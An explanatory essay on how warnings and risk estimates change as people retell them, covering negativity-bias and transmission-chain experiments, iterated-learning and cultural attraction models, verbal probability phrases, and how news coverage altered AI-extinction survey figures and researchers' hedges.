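Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, tested whether people believe statements about hazards more readily than statements about benefits, a tendency they call negatively biased credulity. They wrote two versions of each of ten facts, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit. A fact about a pill, for example, could become "3 percent of people who take it get a rash" or "97 percent of people who take it get no rash". Each participant saw only one version of each fact, in a list presented as excerpts from the news, and rated how likely it was to be true from 1 to 7.

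| Sample | Average for hazards | Average for benefits | Reported effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202 American volunteers | 4.74 | 4.34 | 0.55 |
| 977 American volunteers | 4.59 | 4.16 | 0.58 |

Dividing the difference between the averages by the standard deviation gives an effect size of about 0.48 in both samples, which is slightly below the published figures but still moderate. All four averages are close to the midpoint of the scale, so people were somewhat less doubtful about the hazards but not convinced of them.

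The difference remained when the researchers removed any one of the ten facts. Both samples rated the same facts, so the second sample shows that the result holds for other people, but not whether it holds for other topics. The psychologist Benjamin Hilbig had found a similar difference in Germany with different statements, which makes the finding more secure.

The two versions of a fact are logically equivalent, but people use them differently in conversation. Someone who mentions the 3 percent is warning the listener, while someone who mentions the 97 percent is recommending the pill. Fessler and colleagues accept this and argue that the bias concerns just such warnings and tips. Participants may therefore have been judging what a speaker would imply by stating the fact, as well as the fact itself.

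In the larger sample, people who saw the world as dangerous were more inclined to believe the hazards but no more inclined to believe the benefits. The relationship was very weak, with a standardized coefficient of 0.08, or less than 1 percent of the variation between people. The researchers suggest that such people may be important in spreading beliefs about danger, but they did not measure whether these people passed more on. They also note that believing warnings could make the world seem dangerous, rather than the reverse.

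### What people choose to hear and pass on

Blaine and Boyer (2018) tested which sentences people choose to pass on when they don't have to remember them. According to the American advocacy group ACSH's description of the method, each seed was a paragraph about a product, such as hair dye or running shoes, with two sentences about a threat, two about some other drawback and four neutral ones. Twenty-five people each chose seven of the eight sentences to share, the next 25 chose six from what remained, and so on for five rounds. Sentences about threats survived longest, even when the text called the threat rare or put its likelihood at 2 percent. When the researchers added positive statements with a likelihood of 95 percent, these survived almost as long.

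Blaine and Boyer also asked which sentences people wanted to know more about. Participants wanted details about the unlikely threats 63 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for other negative statements and 34 percent for positive ones. *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior*, from Washington University in St. Louis, presents this as a preference for threats rather than negative information in general.

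Importance could explain much of the result. A 2 percent chance of injury may deserve more attention than a certain but trivial drawback, so a sensible person who had to drop a sentence might keep the one about injury without having any special interest in danger. The task also forced people to pass on most of the sentences, so it shows which ones they favored but not whether they would raise the subject unprompted.

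Boyer also worked with Van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues on *Individual Choose-to-Transmit Decisions Reveal Little Preference for Transmitting Negative or High-Arousal Content* (2018), which found much weaker preferences. The study asked Americans whether they would pass on short stories. People were more willing to tell emotional stories to friends than to strangers or to acquaintances they disliked. Stubbersfield reports that participants preferred positive stories with strangers and negative ones only with friends. The researchers concluded that no major theory of social transmission easily explained their findings.

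Other experiments suggest that the listener matters. Fay and colleagues (2021) found that people favored negative content only when the listener was absent, perhaps because they wanted to make a good impression when the listener was present. That is a reason for caution about the written chains, in which participants never met. Altay and Mercier (2020) found that people were more willing to share arguments for vaccination when these were framed positively, but did not remember them better. Acerbi (2022) compared retelling with sharing and found that the biases toward negative, disgusting and threatening content were stronger in retelling.

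Research on stereotypes shows why a single experiment can mislead about the stage at which a bias acts. Individuals often remember information that contradicts a stereotype slightly better than information that fits it, because it surprises them, although the evidence is inconsistent. In a chain, the information that fits the stereotype tends to survive better. Lyons and Kashima (2006) found this advantage only in chains where people meant to communicate the story to someone, not in chains where they simply recalled it. They argue that people who want to be understood rely on expectations they think the listener shares. Assimilation may therefore result partly from trying to be understood, as well as from failures of memory.

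### Missed threats and false alarms

Fessler and colleagues explain their results by comparing the harm done by two mistakes. Someone who dismisses a true warning about a poisonous plant may die, while someone who believes a false one only misses a meal. Suppose that missing the meal does 1 unit of harm and eating the poison does 100. Avoiding the plant is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the warning is true exceeds 1 in 100. There is no similar general rule for claims about benefits, because missing a good hunting ground may be either more or less harmful than walking to an empty one. The researchers conclude that natural selection favored people who believed warnings readily, much as engineers make smoke detectors sensitive enough to go off when someone burns toast.

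This account fits the higher ratings for hazards. It also fits the survival of Blaine and Boyer's 2 percent threats, since a small chance of a large loss can justify a warning. But that reasoning justifies taking a precaution, which is different from believing the warning. The participants were rating truth, and a person can avoid the plant while thinking it is probably harmless. People could also learn from their own lives that ignoring warnings tends to do more harm than heeding them. The experiments do not distinguish such learning from an inherited tendency, and the researchers did not measure how much either mistake harmed human ancestors.

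The argument is even weaker as an explanation of why people pass warnings on, because a missed threat harms the listener rather than the teller. Tellers need another motive, and Boyer and Parren (2015) propose one in *Threat-related information suggests competence*. In five studies, they asked people which of two sources was more knowledgeable when only one had mentioned a threat. The results suggest that mentioning danger makes a source seem more competent, so people may spread warnings partly to look well informed.

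Fessler and colleagues also looked for the bias in existing beliefs. Coders judged whether each of 220 popular urban legends described a hazard and whether it described a benefit. They answered yes 78 percent of the time for hazards and 24 percent of the time for benefits. For 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, the figures were 62 and 42 percent. The theory predicts this imbalance, but it would also appear if bad news were more memorable or made a better story. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of belief from those of a general negativity bias.

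A stronger response to ancient dangers than to modern ones would be better evidence for an evolved mechanism. Stubbersfield describes experiments in which people imagined surviving in a foreign grassland and rated how useful various words were to their survival. They later remembered the words better than people who had processed them in other ways. This advantage disappeared in a more modern scenario, as an evolutionary account would predict, but it also depends on the type of material. If memory favors ancient dangers, people should remember a warning about snakes better than one about software.

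### Which bias has the best support

The preference for social information has the best support in experiments where people retell material from memory. Several teams have found it with different material, and it has held up when tested directly against a preference for threats. In *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex* (Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn, 2015), which used urban legends as the starting material, people retained social information better than information about survival. This advantage disappeared when people chose which legends to read or pass on. The study included no neutral legends, so those choices do not show whether people found social and threatening content equally attractive or equally unattractive.

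The evidence is less clear on whether social content also survives better than negative content. Little and Dunstone describe an experiment in which people remembered more from stories with negative emotional content than from stories with social, survival or counterintuitive content. Berl and colleagues (2021) found that all four kinds of content influenced retelling more than the prestige of the speaker's accent did. A warning's content may therefore matter more than the apparent status of the person giving it, at least when accent is the only sign of that status.

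Stubbersfield instead considers the evidence strongest for emotionally arousing content, which has support at the stages of receiving, remembering and passing on information. However, much of the evidence on attention comes from pictures and faces, and Van Leeuwen and colleagues found little preference for arousing stories when people chose what to tell. In *Social transmission favours the ‘morally good’ over the ‘merely arousing’*, Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019) ran transmission chains to test whether all moral content survives better, or only the morally bad or the morally good. They found an advantage for morally good content but not for moral content as a whole. A simple preference for bad news would have favored morally bad content.

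## Models of why retellings converge

The material in Bartlett's chains drifted toward forms the participants already knew. Content biases help explain which details survive such a chain, but they are less useful for predicting what version it will settle on, or whether chains that start from different messages will converge. The most precise answers to these questions come from mathematical models of how languages change.

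### Why a chain can end at the shared prior

People learn a language from others who once learned it the same way, a process that linguists call iterated learning. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where it leads if every learner follows Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

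Here h is a hypothesis and d is the evidence, which in a transmission chain is the message. P(h) is the prior, and P(d | h) is how likely the message would be if the hypothesis were true. P(h | d) is the revised belief, called the posterior. Dividing by P(d), the overall probability of the message, makes the posteriors for all the hypotheses add up to 1.

Suppose people are discussing whether a bridge is safe or unsafe, and everyone starts out thinking there is a 60 percent chance it is unsafe. Each teller settles on one view and makes one remark to the next person. Half the remarks, such as "They closed a lane on Sunday", fit both views equally well. The rest fit the teller's view 95 percent of the time and the opposite view 5 percent of the time, because people sometimes express themselves badly. The numbers come from Griffiths and Kalish's example about two languages.

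A listener who hears a remark that fits "unsafe" gives that view a posterior probability of 97 percent. The probability is 7 percent after a remark that fits "sound" and 60 percent after a vague one. Griffiths and Kalish first considered learners who sample from the posterior, meaning they adopt each view with its posterior probability, so a listener at 97 percent would adopt "unsafe" 97 times in 100. The table shows how often the teller at each position in the chain would believe that the bridge is unsafe.

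| Retellings so far | If the first teller believes "unsafe" | If the first teller believes "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 76% | 36% |
| 2 | 66% | 50% |
| 3 | 63% | 56% |
| 4 | 61% | 58% |
| 5 | 60% | 59% |

After five retellings, the first teller's belief makes almost no difference. The chance that a teller believes "unsafe" is about 60 percent either way, which is the prior.

To see why, imagine 100 chains in which 60 of the current tellers believe "unsafe" and 40 believe "sound". Of the people listening to "unsafe" tellers, 24 percent adopt "sound", and of those listening to "sound" tellers, 36 percent adopt "unsafe". That is about 14 switches in each direction, so the split stays at 60 to 40. At any other split the switches don't cancel. If 90 tellers believed "unsafe", about 22 chains would switch to "sound" and only about four would switch to "unsafe".

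Griffiths and Kalish proved that the same thing happens with any set of hypotheses and any kind of message. If tellers' views match the prior, each message d occurs with frequency P(d), and the next tellers adopt h with frequency

Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = P(h),

where the sum runs over all possible messages. The next tellers' views therefore match the prior too. A standard theorem about such chains adds that they will reach this distribution from any starting point, as long as tellers can eventually move from any view to any other. If every remark revealed the teller's view perfectly, nobody would ever switch and the seed would last forever.

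The seed's influence fades because it enters the chain only once, while every learner applies the prior again. Giving each learner more evidence slows this fading but does not change where the chain ends. Griffiths and Kalish showed that a large population in which everyone learns from a random member, rather than from the previous person in a chain, ends with the same proportions.

This result describes the average over many chains. A single chain keeps switching, so about four bridge chains in ten would end with "sound". Griffiths and Kalish also define the prior broadly, to include not just what people would say they believe but everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, such as limits on memory. A chain could therefore drift toward a version that nobody believed beforehand, simply because it is easy to remember.

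### How a weak bias can grow

Instead of sampling, a learner might always pick the hypothesis with the highest posterior. In the bridge example, everyone who hears a vague remark would choose "unsafe", because 60 percent is higher than 40. Someone who believes "unsafe" passes that view on 97.5 percent of the time, but someone who believes "sound" passes on "sound" only 47.5 percent of the time. In the long run, about 95 percent of tellers believe the bridge is unsafe, although each started with only a mild leaning that way.

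The size of the leaning hardly matters. A prior of 51 percent gives the same 95 percent, because tellers still interpret every vague remark as "unsafe". Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, argued from this kind of result that features found in all languages may reflect only weak biases in individual learners. Similarly, even if every chain of retold warnings ended in alarm, each teller might be only weakly inclined to be alarmed.

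Vagueness causes the exaggeration. If only a tenth of the remarks were vague, the proportion believing "unsafe" would settle at 76 percent. That is more than a prior of 60 percent but less than a prior of 90 percent, so picking the most probable view can also weaken a strong bias. Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, likewise concluded that the relationship between learners' biases and the resulting languages is not straightforward.

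Griffiths and Kalish found a similar effect of scarce evidence when they simulated learners choosing among 260 tiny languages, each of which matched four meanings to four words. Four of the languages were regular, with each part of a word standing for part of its meaning, and the prior gave these four half of the total probability. Learners who sampled a language in proportion to its probability spoke a regular one about half the time. Learners who picked the most probable language after a single example spoke only regular languages. With ten examples, they sometimes adopted other languages but soon returned to a regular one.

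It isn't clear whether people sample hypotheses or pick the most probable one. Griffiths and Kalish defend sampling by pointing out that people in many experiments choose options roughly in proportion to their probability. But picking the most probable hypothesis gives a listener the best chance of recovering what the teller thought. Someone who wants to repeat a warning correctly therefore has a reason to pick it, and would then be more likely to turn vague wording into a definite claim.

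### Tellers with different priors

The proof assumes that everyone has the same prior, which is unlikely for most subjects that people argue about. *When extremists win*, by Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, reports four simulation studies and an experiment on chains whose members have different priors. The learners with the strongest biases had a disproportionate effect, and the outcome could differ both from the average prior and from what any individual believed. For example, if 10 percent of people were certain of one view and 90 percent of another, the chains would not necessarily end in those proportions or somewhere between the two views. Navarro and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot use these chains to uncover people's priors when individuals differ a great deal.

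The other important assumption is that tellers learn only from one another. According to Navarro and colleagues, Perfors and Navarro found earlier that chains end closer to what the evidence supports when learners' messages also depend on events in the world. Tellers' priors should therefore influence a forecast about the distant future, which nobody can check yet, more than a warning about a local river that people can go and look at.

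### When danger rises and when it falls

The influence equation from the triclosan experiments allows a similar calculation for the danger in a message. Rearranged, it gives a listener's new concern as (1 − α)C₀ + αs, a weighted average of the prior and the message signal. Suppose that each teller's message simply expresses that new concern, so that its signal equals the concern. Then

s(next) = (1 − α)C₀ + αs

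The following illustration uses the published estimate of 0.45 for α and assumes that everyone in a chain has the same prior.

| Prior, C₀ | Seed | First retelling | Second retelling | Third retelling | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Each retelling keeps 45 percent of the remaining gap between the message and the audience's prior, so less than 2 percent of the original gap is left after five retellings. A message becomes less alarming with retelling if it starts out more alarming than the prior, and more alarming if it starts out less so. So the same notice could become more frightening in a worried town and less frightening in a calm one, even if people in both towns treated it the same way.

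Whether the first row shows amplification depends on whether a researcher compares people's concern before and after hearing the message or compares the messages themselves. The first listener's concern rises from 0.30 to 0.53, while the message falls from 0.80 to 0.53.

If α was close to zero in the flu-vaccination chains, the first retelling would already have matched the tellers' prior, and no further change would have built up over the next two.

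Tellers may also make every message somewhat more negative than their own concern, perhaps because harms seem more worth mentioning. If this tilt is a constant b, the end point moves to

C₀ + b / (1 − α)

With a prior of 0.3 and a tilt of 0.1, the messages settle at 0.48. The shift is larger than the tilt itself because each listener takes in part of the previous teller's tilt and then adds a new one. Even with the tilt, the seed of 0.80 would fall, and only a seed below 0.48 would rise. More generally, the danger in the model rises if the seed is below C₀ + b / (1 − α) and falls if it is above.

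Tellers who are hard to influence have more effect on the average message. Suppose half the tellers have a prior of 0.9 and an α of 0.1, the other half have a prior of 0.3 and an α of 0.7, and each teller is chosen at random. With no tilt, the average message settles at 0.75, above the average prior of 0.6, because the worried tellers are harder to influence. If the two groups swapped α values, it would settle at 0.45.

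These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They leave out the −0.14 term in the line that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted. Including it would lower each end point by about 0.25.

### Do messages express the teller's concern?

Popovic and colleagues measured both concern and message signal in the stress experiment, so their data can test the assumption that a message expresses its teller's concern. The control group's average concern after reading was about 0.50, but its messages had a signal of about 0.77. In the stressed group, the figures were 0.44 and 0.73. Both groups wrote messages much more negative than their own concern, so the simple version of the model fails.

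Adding a tilt of 0.27 closes the gap for the control group. With that group's prior of 0.26 and α of 0.43, the end point becomes about 0.74 instead of 0.26. A chain that started from the articles, which had a signal of 0.81, would then become slightly less negative over time. The original triclosan chains started from the same articles but became more negative between the first conversation and the tenth. A constant tilt estimated from one written message therefore predicts the wrong direction of change for a chain of conversations.

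The 0.27 also shouldn't be read as the amount by which people exaggerate. Concern is a mark on a line and the signal is a share of sentences, so 0.50 on one scale may not correspond to 0.50 on the other. A moderately worried person may naturally mention three harms for every benefit. The participants had just read mostly negative articles, and many may have summarized them without considering how worried they were. Finally, writing the summaries may have changed their minds before they gave their second rating.

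Comparing individuals avoids the problem of where the two scales start. Everyone read the same articles, so if α is 0.45, someone whose initial concern was 10 points higher out of 100 should write a message with a signal 0.055 higher. Popovic and colleagues report a regression in which the difference was about 0.03, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.04. People's priors affected what they wrote, but by about half as much as the model predicts. Random error in the first rating could account for some of the shortfall.

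The version without a tilt also has difficulty explaining the chains about nuclear energy and food additives. These chains began with balanced articles, which have a signal of 0.50. With participants' average concern as the prior, this version predicts that messages would drift down to 0.48 for nuclear energy and 0.36 for additives, but they averaged 0.74 and 0.65. If those averages are treated as end points and α is 0.45, the tilt is 0.14 for nuclear energy and 0.16 for additives. This rough calculation suggests that nuclear messages were more negative because people were more worried to begin with, not because they tilted their messages more. The averages include early messages that may not have settled, so this explanation is only a possibility worth testing.

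### Cultural attraction theory

In the illustration without a tilt, retellings tend to change toward the prior, whatever version they start from. This makes the prior an attractor, a concept the anthropologist Dan Sperber set out in 1996. According to cultural attraction theory, which grew out of this concept, culture is stable mainly because people reconstruct ideas in similar ways, not because they copy them faithfully.

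*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. If all the students write the correct spelling in their notes, it survives because they already knew it. Perfect copying would have preserved the mistake. Similarly, a child can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but has to work out its meaning from what the speaker seems to be talking about.

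In this theory, a factor of attraction is anything that makes people change things in the same direction. Some factors are psychological. Claidière and colleagues argue that people agree on the most typical red because they have similar color vision, even though each child hears the word applied to different objects. Others are environmental. Fishhook makers adapt their designs to the local fish, so hooks in one place may become similar even if their makers don't copy each other closely. A prior is therefore one factor among several, and a headline or institution that everyone encounters could be another.

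The theory differs most clearly from accounts based on selection. In Darwinian selection, a variant spreads because it leaves more copies of itself than its rivals do. Claidière and colleagues contrast this with an imaginary community that has borrowed the Latin word "data" and pronounces it either "dar-ta" or "day-ta". At each step, every use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one. Every "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", because English speakers adjust the word to fit English sounds, while every "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". Even if "day-ta" starts at one use in a thousand, it ends at 86 percent. It becomes more common, though both pronunciations are copied at the same rate, because speakers keep changing "dar-ta" to "day-ta". Selection is the special case in which such changes are so rare that only the rates of copying matter.

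Both processes could make a warning more alarming. Selection would do this if people who heard an alarming version told more friends than people who heard a mild one. Attraction could do it even if everyone told the same number of friends, as long as people who heard the mild version tended to make it alarming. A linear transmission chain cannot show selection between whole messages, because the experimenter gives every version exactly one listener. Selection can still act on the details within a message, because each retelling has limited space for them. But when tellers turn an ambiguous event into a bad one, as participants did in *The sky is falling*, they change the content, which fits attraction better.

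### The selectionist reply

Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, argue that cultural evolution does not require ideas to replicate. They were defending models that Sperber and others had attacked. The critics had argued that ideas, unlike genes, do not come in separate units, that people pass them on very inaccurately, and that listeners reconstruct them under the influence of attractors. According to Henrich and Boyd, the critics concluded that models of replicating ideas are inappropriate, and that learning selectively from certain people can explain neither stable traditions nor gradual improvement over generations.

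Selection can work without exact copying when a story has two strong attractors. Attraction reduces the story to two versions, and selection determines which becomes more common. Suppose a rumor about a well can take any form from "the water is fine" to "the water is poisoned", and everyone who hears something in between pushes it to one extreme or the other. Nobody copies exactly, yet nearly everyone soon holds one of the two versions. If each person who believes the water is poisoned tells three others, and each person who believes it is fine tells two, an even split becomes 88 percent "poisoned" after five rounds.

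A message can also stay stable when individuals copy it inexactly. Claidière and colleagues accept that people can cancel out copying errors by averaging what several people tell them, or by all learning from the same trusted person. A strict transmission chain rules out averaging, so the design may cause some of the drift that experimenters observe. Someone who hears a warning from several friends might preserve it better than someone who hears it from one.

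The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Morin, defending attraction theory against reviewers of his book *How Traditions Live and Die*, says the theory shares many features with other theories of cultural evolution. Claidière and colleagues think that how much selection contributes is an empirical question, and that the answer differs between traditions.

### Naming attractors after the fact

A more serious objection is that the theory can seem to explain any result. Whether a rumor becomes more frightening or duller, someone can say that it moved toward an attractor. Claidière and colleagues leave themselves open to this objection because their formal sketch defines an attractor as any type whose relative frequency tends to increase. Under that definition, it is circular to say that a version spread because it was an attractor.

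They avoid the circularity by agreeing that an attractor is a statistical pattern and explains nothing. The explanation, they write, has to come from the factors of attraction. This answers the logical objection but leaves a practical one, because a researcher who knows how a chain ended can usually think of a factor that would have led there. Bartlett's account of the owl that became a cat has this weakness. Cats were familiar to his subjects, but so were owls, so no one could have predicted from familiarity alone which animal would appear in the retellings.

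In *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz (2018) replied to several years of criticism and described cultural attraction theory as a research agenda for developing causal explanations. If so, a failed prediction would count against a particular explanation but not against the agenda itself, which makes the quality of the individual explanations more important.

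Iterated learning does better here because it ties the end point to people's priors, which researchers can measure in advance. They could ask one group of people for their priors, use them to predict where chains should end, and then run the chains with other people from the same population. They would need seeds on both sides of the predicted end point, since a message that becomes steadily more negative might be approaching an attractor or simply moving in one direction. The triclosan and nuclear experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because every chain on a topic began with the same articles.

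## What happens to probabilities in retelling

The waterworks notice began with one home in fifty. The first teller replaced this with "some homes", so anyone later who wanted a number had to guess. Risk estimates often change this way, when one person turns a number into a phrase and someone further along turns the phrase back into a number, which may be quite different. Erev and Cohen (1990) described how people like to receive probabilities as numbers but prefer to express them in words, which helps explain why people replace the number with a phrase.

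### What people take the phrases to mean

*Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by the CIA analyst Sherman Kent, describes how people can attach different probabilities to the same phrase. In 1951 Kent's office had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 percent. The official had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

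Kent proposed fixed probability ranges for a few phrases, and other organizations later drew up their own. A 10 percent probability falls under a discouraging phrase on each of these scales.

| Scale | Phrase that covers 10 percent | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Kent (1964) | Almost certainly not | About 2–12% |
| US intelligence community | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Unlikely | 0–33% |
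| 2016 survey of AI researchers | Quite unlikely | 0–20% |

The last row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which asked researchers how likely it was that an argument about rapidly self-improving AI was broadly correct. The people who wrote each of the four scales chose its ranges, so the table shows what a writer should mean by a phrase, not what readers understand by it.

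Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences from the climate panel's reports conveyed. Their figures were closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, for likely and unlikely events alike, even when they had the panel's definitions to hand. Budescu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 24 countries in 2014. If this holds in conversation, putting probabilities into words will usually make small risks seem larger and near-certainties seem less certain. Part of the pattern may be error, because someone who misreads "very unlikely" has far more room to guess too high than too low, but the effect on the next person in a chain would be the same.

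Wintle and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with 924 people and the American intelligence scale. When readers saw only the phrases, 32 percent of their interpretations on average matched the official ranges. Printing the range in brackets after each phrase raised this to 66 percent. Putting the ranges in a pop-up note or a separate window, where readers had to look for them, made little difference. So a writer who wants an estimate to survive retelling should put the number next to the phrase, although someone retelling it from memory can still drop the number.

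### From 10 percent to "a real chance" and back

Suppose a researcher thinks a disaster has a 10 percent probability and tells a friend that there is "a real chance" of it. The closest phrase with a published range is "a real possibility", from an online survey that Andrew and Michael Mauboussin described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2018. Most respondents put it between about 20 and 80 percent. If the friend understands "a real chance" the same way, her estimate will be two to eight times the researcher's. If she settles on 50 percent, she might tell the next person that it could go either way, and later listeners would have no reason to think of 10 percent.

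If the researcher had said "very unlikely" and the friend had followed the intelligence scale, her figure would have stayed between 5 and 20 percent. So the error in the first version comes largely from the researcher's choice of words rather than from faulty memory.

The example leaves out what the friend already believes. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found in 1986 that people read a higher number into the same phrase when the event was more common, so a "likely" snowfall seems more probable in December than in October. Someone who considers the disaster absurd could hear "a real chance" and think of 1 percent. The listener's prior has more influence when the phrase is vague, as it did with the vague remarks about the bridge in Griffiths and Kalish's model. The same estimate could then rise as one audience retells it and fall as another does.

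None of the transmission chains described so far tracked a stated probability as several people retold it in their own words. Blaine and Boyer's participants passed on sentences containing percentages, but they chose from ready-made sentences rather than rephrasing them. The studies of verbal probability measure a single translation, usually from a phrase to a number. Any drift over a longer chain has to be inferred from those single steps, and errors could cancel out as well as add up.

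### The same number with opposite conclusions

"There is some chance of rain" and "rain is unlikely" can both describe a probability of 20 percent, but the first draws attention to the possibility that it will rain and the second to the possibility that it won't. Psychologists call this property directionality. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun studied it in the 1990s by asking people to complete sentences. People gave reasons why the event might happen after a phrase like "there is some chance, because", and reasons why it might not after "it is unlikely, because".

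The difference also affects advice. In an experiment that Teigen and Brun published in 1999, people advised a friend with migraine on whether to try a new treatment. They recommended it much more often when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help than when they read that this was "quite uncertain", even though people translate the two phrases into similar numbers.

Directionality could therefore change a risk message even when every listener understands the probability correctly. Hearing that there is "some chance" of a catastrophe may prompt a teller to add reasons for expecting one, while hearing that a catastrophe is "unlikely" may prompt the teller to add reassurance. The next listener receives these additions along with the original phrase, so the two versions could end up recommending different things.

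### How reporters lose hedges

A retelling can drop a speaker's hedges, the words that limit how far they stand behind a claim. In September 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton discussed the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade on the BBC. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that Hinton "says that there is a 10 per cent chance". It quoted his remark about the figure not seeming unreasonable in the next sentence but left out his admission that nobody knows how to make the estimate. It also said that AI "could" kill everyone "potentially" within a decade. These cautious-sounding words make the claim harder to interpret, because a 10 percent chance that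 something could happen is not the same as a 10 percent chance that it will.

A risk estimate can change even within a single article. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of extinction at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". The summary at the top attributes the estimate to several people, "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", and changes the period to "this decade", which shortens it from ten years to little more than four. Keeping the same probability over the shorter period more than doubles the implied risk per year. The summary appears to combine Hubinger's number with a deadline from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and whom the article quotes as saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of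 the decade".

Each of these examples is a single retelling, and the change was noticed because the original words are on record. They show how a hedge can disappear but not how often reporters drop one, because people don't quote the retellings that kept the hedge.

### The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction

The best-known number in public debate about AI danger comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, run by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts contacted 4,271 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17 percent) replied. One question asked them to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5 percent, and 48 percent of respondents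 gave it at least 10 percent.

The wording leaves open what else might count as extremely bad, so AI Impacts added two more explicit questions that year. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* describes them as a check. The first asked for the probability of AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median of its 149 answers was 5 percent. The second asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and the median of its 162 answers was 10 percent.

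The second figure is higher even though it covers only one way AI could cause the outcome. A disaster from loss of control cannot be more probable than the same disaster from AI in general. The two groups were small and had different people in them, so chance may explain some of the gap, but naming a specific cause can also make an outcome easier to imagine.

*No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a critique of the claim, includes two popular versions of it. One is by Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, and the other is from a *Time* article by the physicist Max Tegmark.

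| Version | Whose opinion | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, long-run effects | 48 percent of respondents | At least 10 percent | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" |
| Survey, loss of control | Median of 162 respondents | 10 percent | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, through inability to control AI |
| Harris | Half of AI researchers | 10 percent or greater | Extinction through inability to control AI |
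| Tegmark | Half of AI researchers | At least 10 percent | Extinction |

Harris and Tegmark both kept the number but lost detail about what it meant. Both described the respondents as AI researchers in general, and both left out disempowerment, which would include a future where people are alive but have permanently lost control of their affairs. Leaving it out makes the claim more frightening, and the survey doesn't support the result, because someone who gives 10 percent to the two outcomes together might give extinction alone 9 percent or 1 percent. Only Harris kept the cause. It isn't clear whether either man worked from the survey itself or from somebody else's account of it, so the table compares versions and does not reconstruct a chain.

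The critique's author instead complains of a 4 percent response rate, calculated by dividing the 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted. This is misleading because most participants never saw that question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics, Grace explains that the researchers assigned the versions of the question at random and that every respondent also received a similar one. Random assignment makes each group smaller but not less typical. If 162 people were a random sample of the profession, a result of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

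The 17 percent response rate is a more serious weakness, since people who worry about AI may have been keener to reply. The researchers checked for this in the 2023 round by comparing groups, and the journal article by Korzekwa and colleagues reports that most groups responded at similar rates. That is somewhat reassuring, but the more worried members of each group could still have been the ones who answered.

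Writers could accurately summarize the same survey answers with different numbers. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent, while 48 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or higher. Both figures are correct because people favor round numbers and almost nobody chose anything between 5 and 10. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that another 25 percent put the chance at zero. Of these three figures, the one that spread was that nearly half of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance.

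### The later surveys

In their 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) got answers from 2,778 researchers and asked 1,321 of them the general question about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was again 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because some people gave very high figures. IFLScience called the 5 percent "the mean prediction", which could make the survey sound milder, since the actual mean was more than three times as high. Gizmodo mentioned neither the median nor disempowerment and reported a 5 percent chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity, which could make the survey sound more deadly.

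Small words changed too. IFLScience quotes the researchers as writing that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents saw a "greater than 10 percent" chance, while the journal version has "at least 10 percent". The difference could be large, because many respondents chose round numbers and anyone who answered exactly 10 percent is counted only under the journal's wording.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* correctly reported the median, with half of respondents giving 5 percent or more, but criticized the framing of the question. The wording matters, since the share of respondents giving at least 10 percent ranged from 38 to 51 percent depending on the question. That variation is a reason to report the wording with the number, but it does not show that any one version produces the wrong answer.

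Academic papers have preserved the details better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 question in full, with the number of answers, the median and the mean. Someone writing a paper can copy from the source, which people usually can't do when retelling something in conversation.

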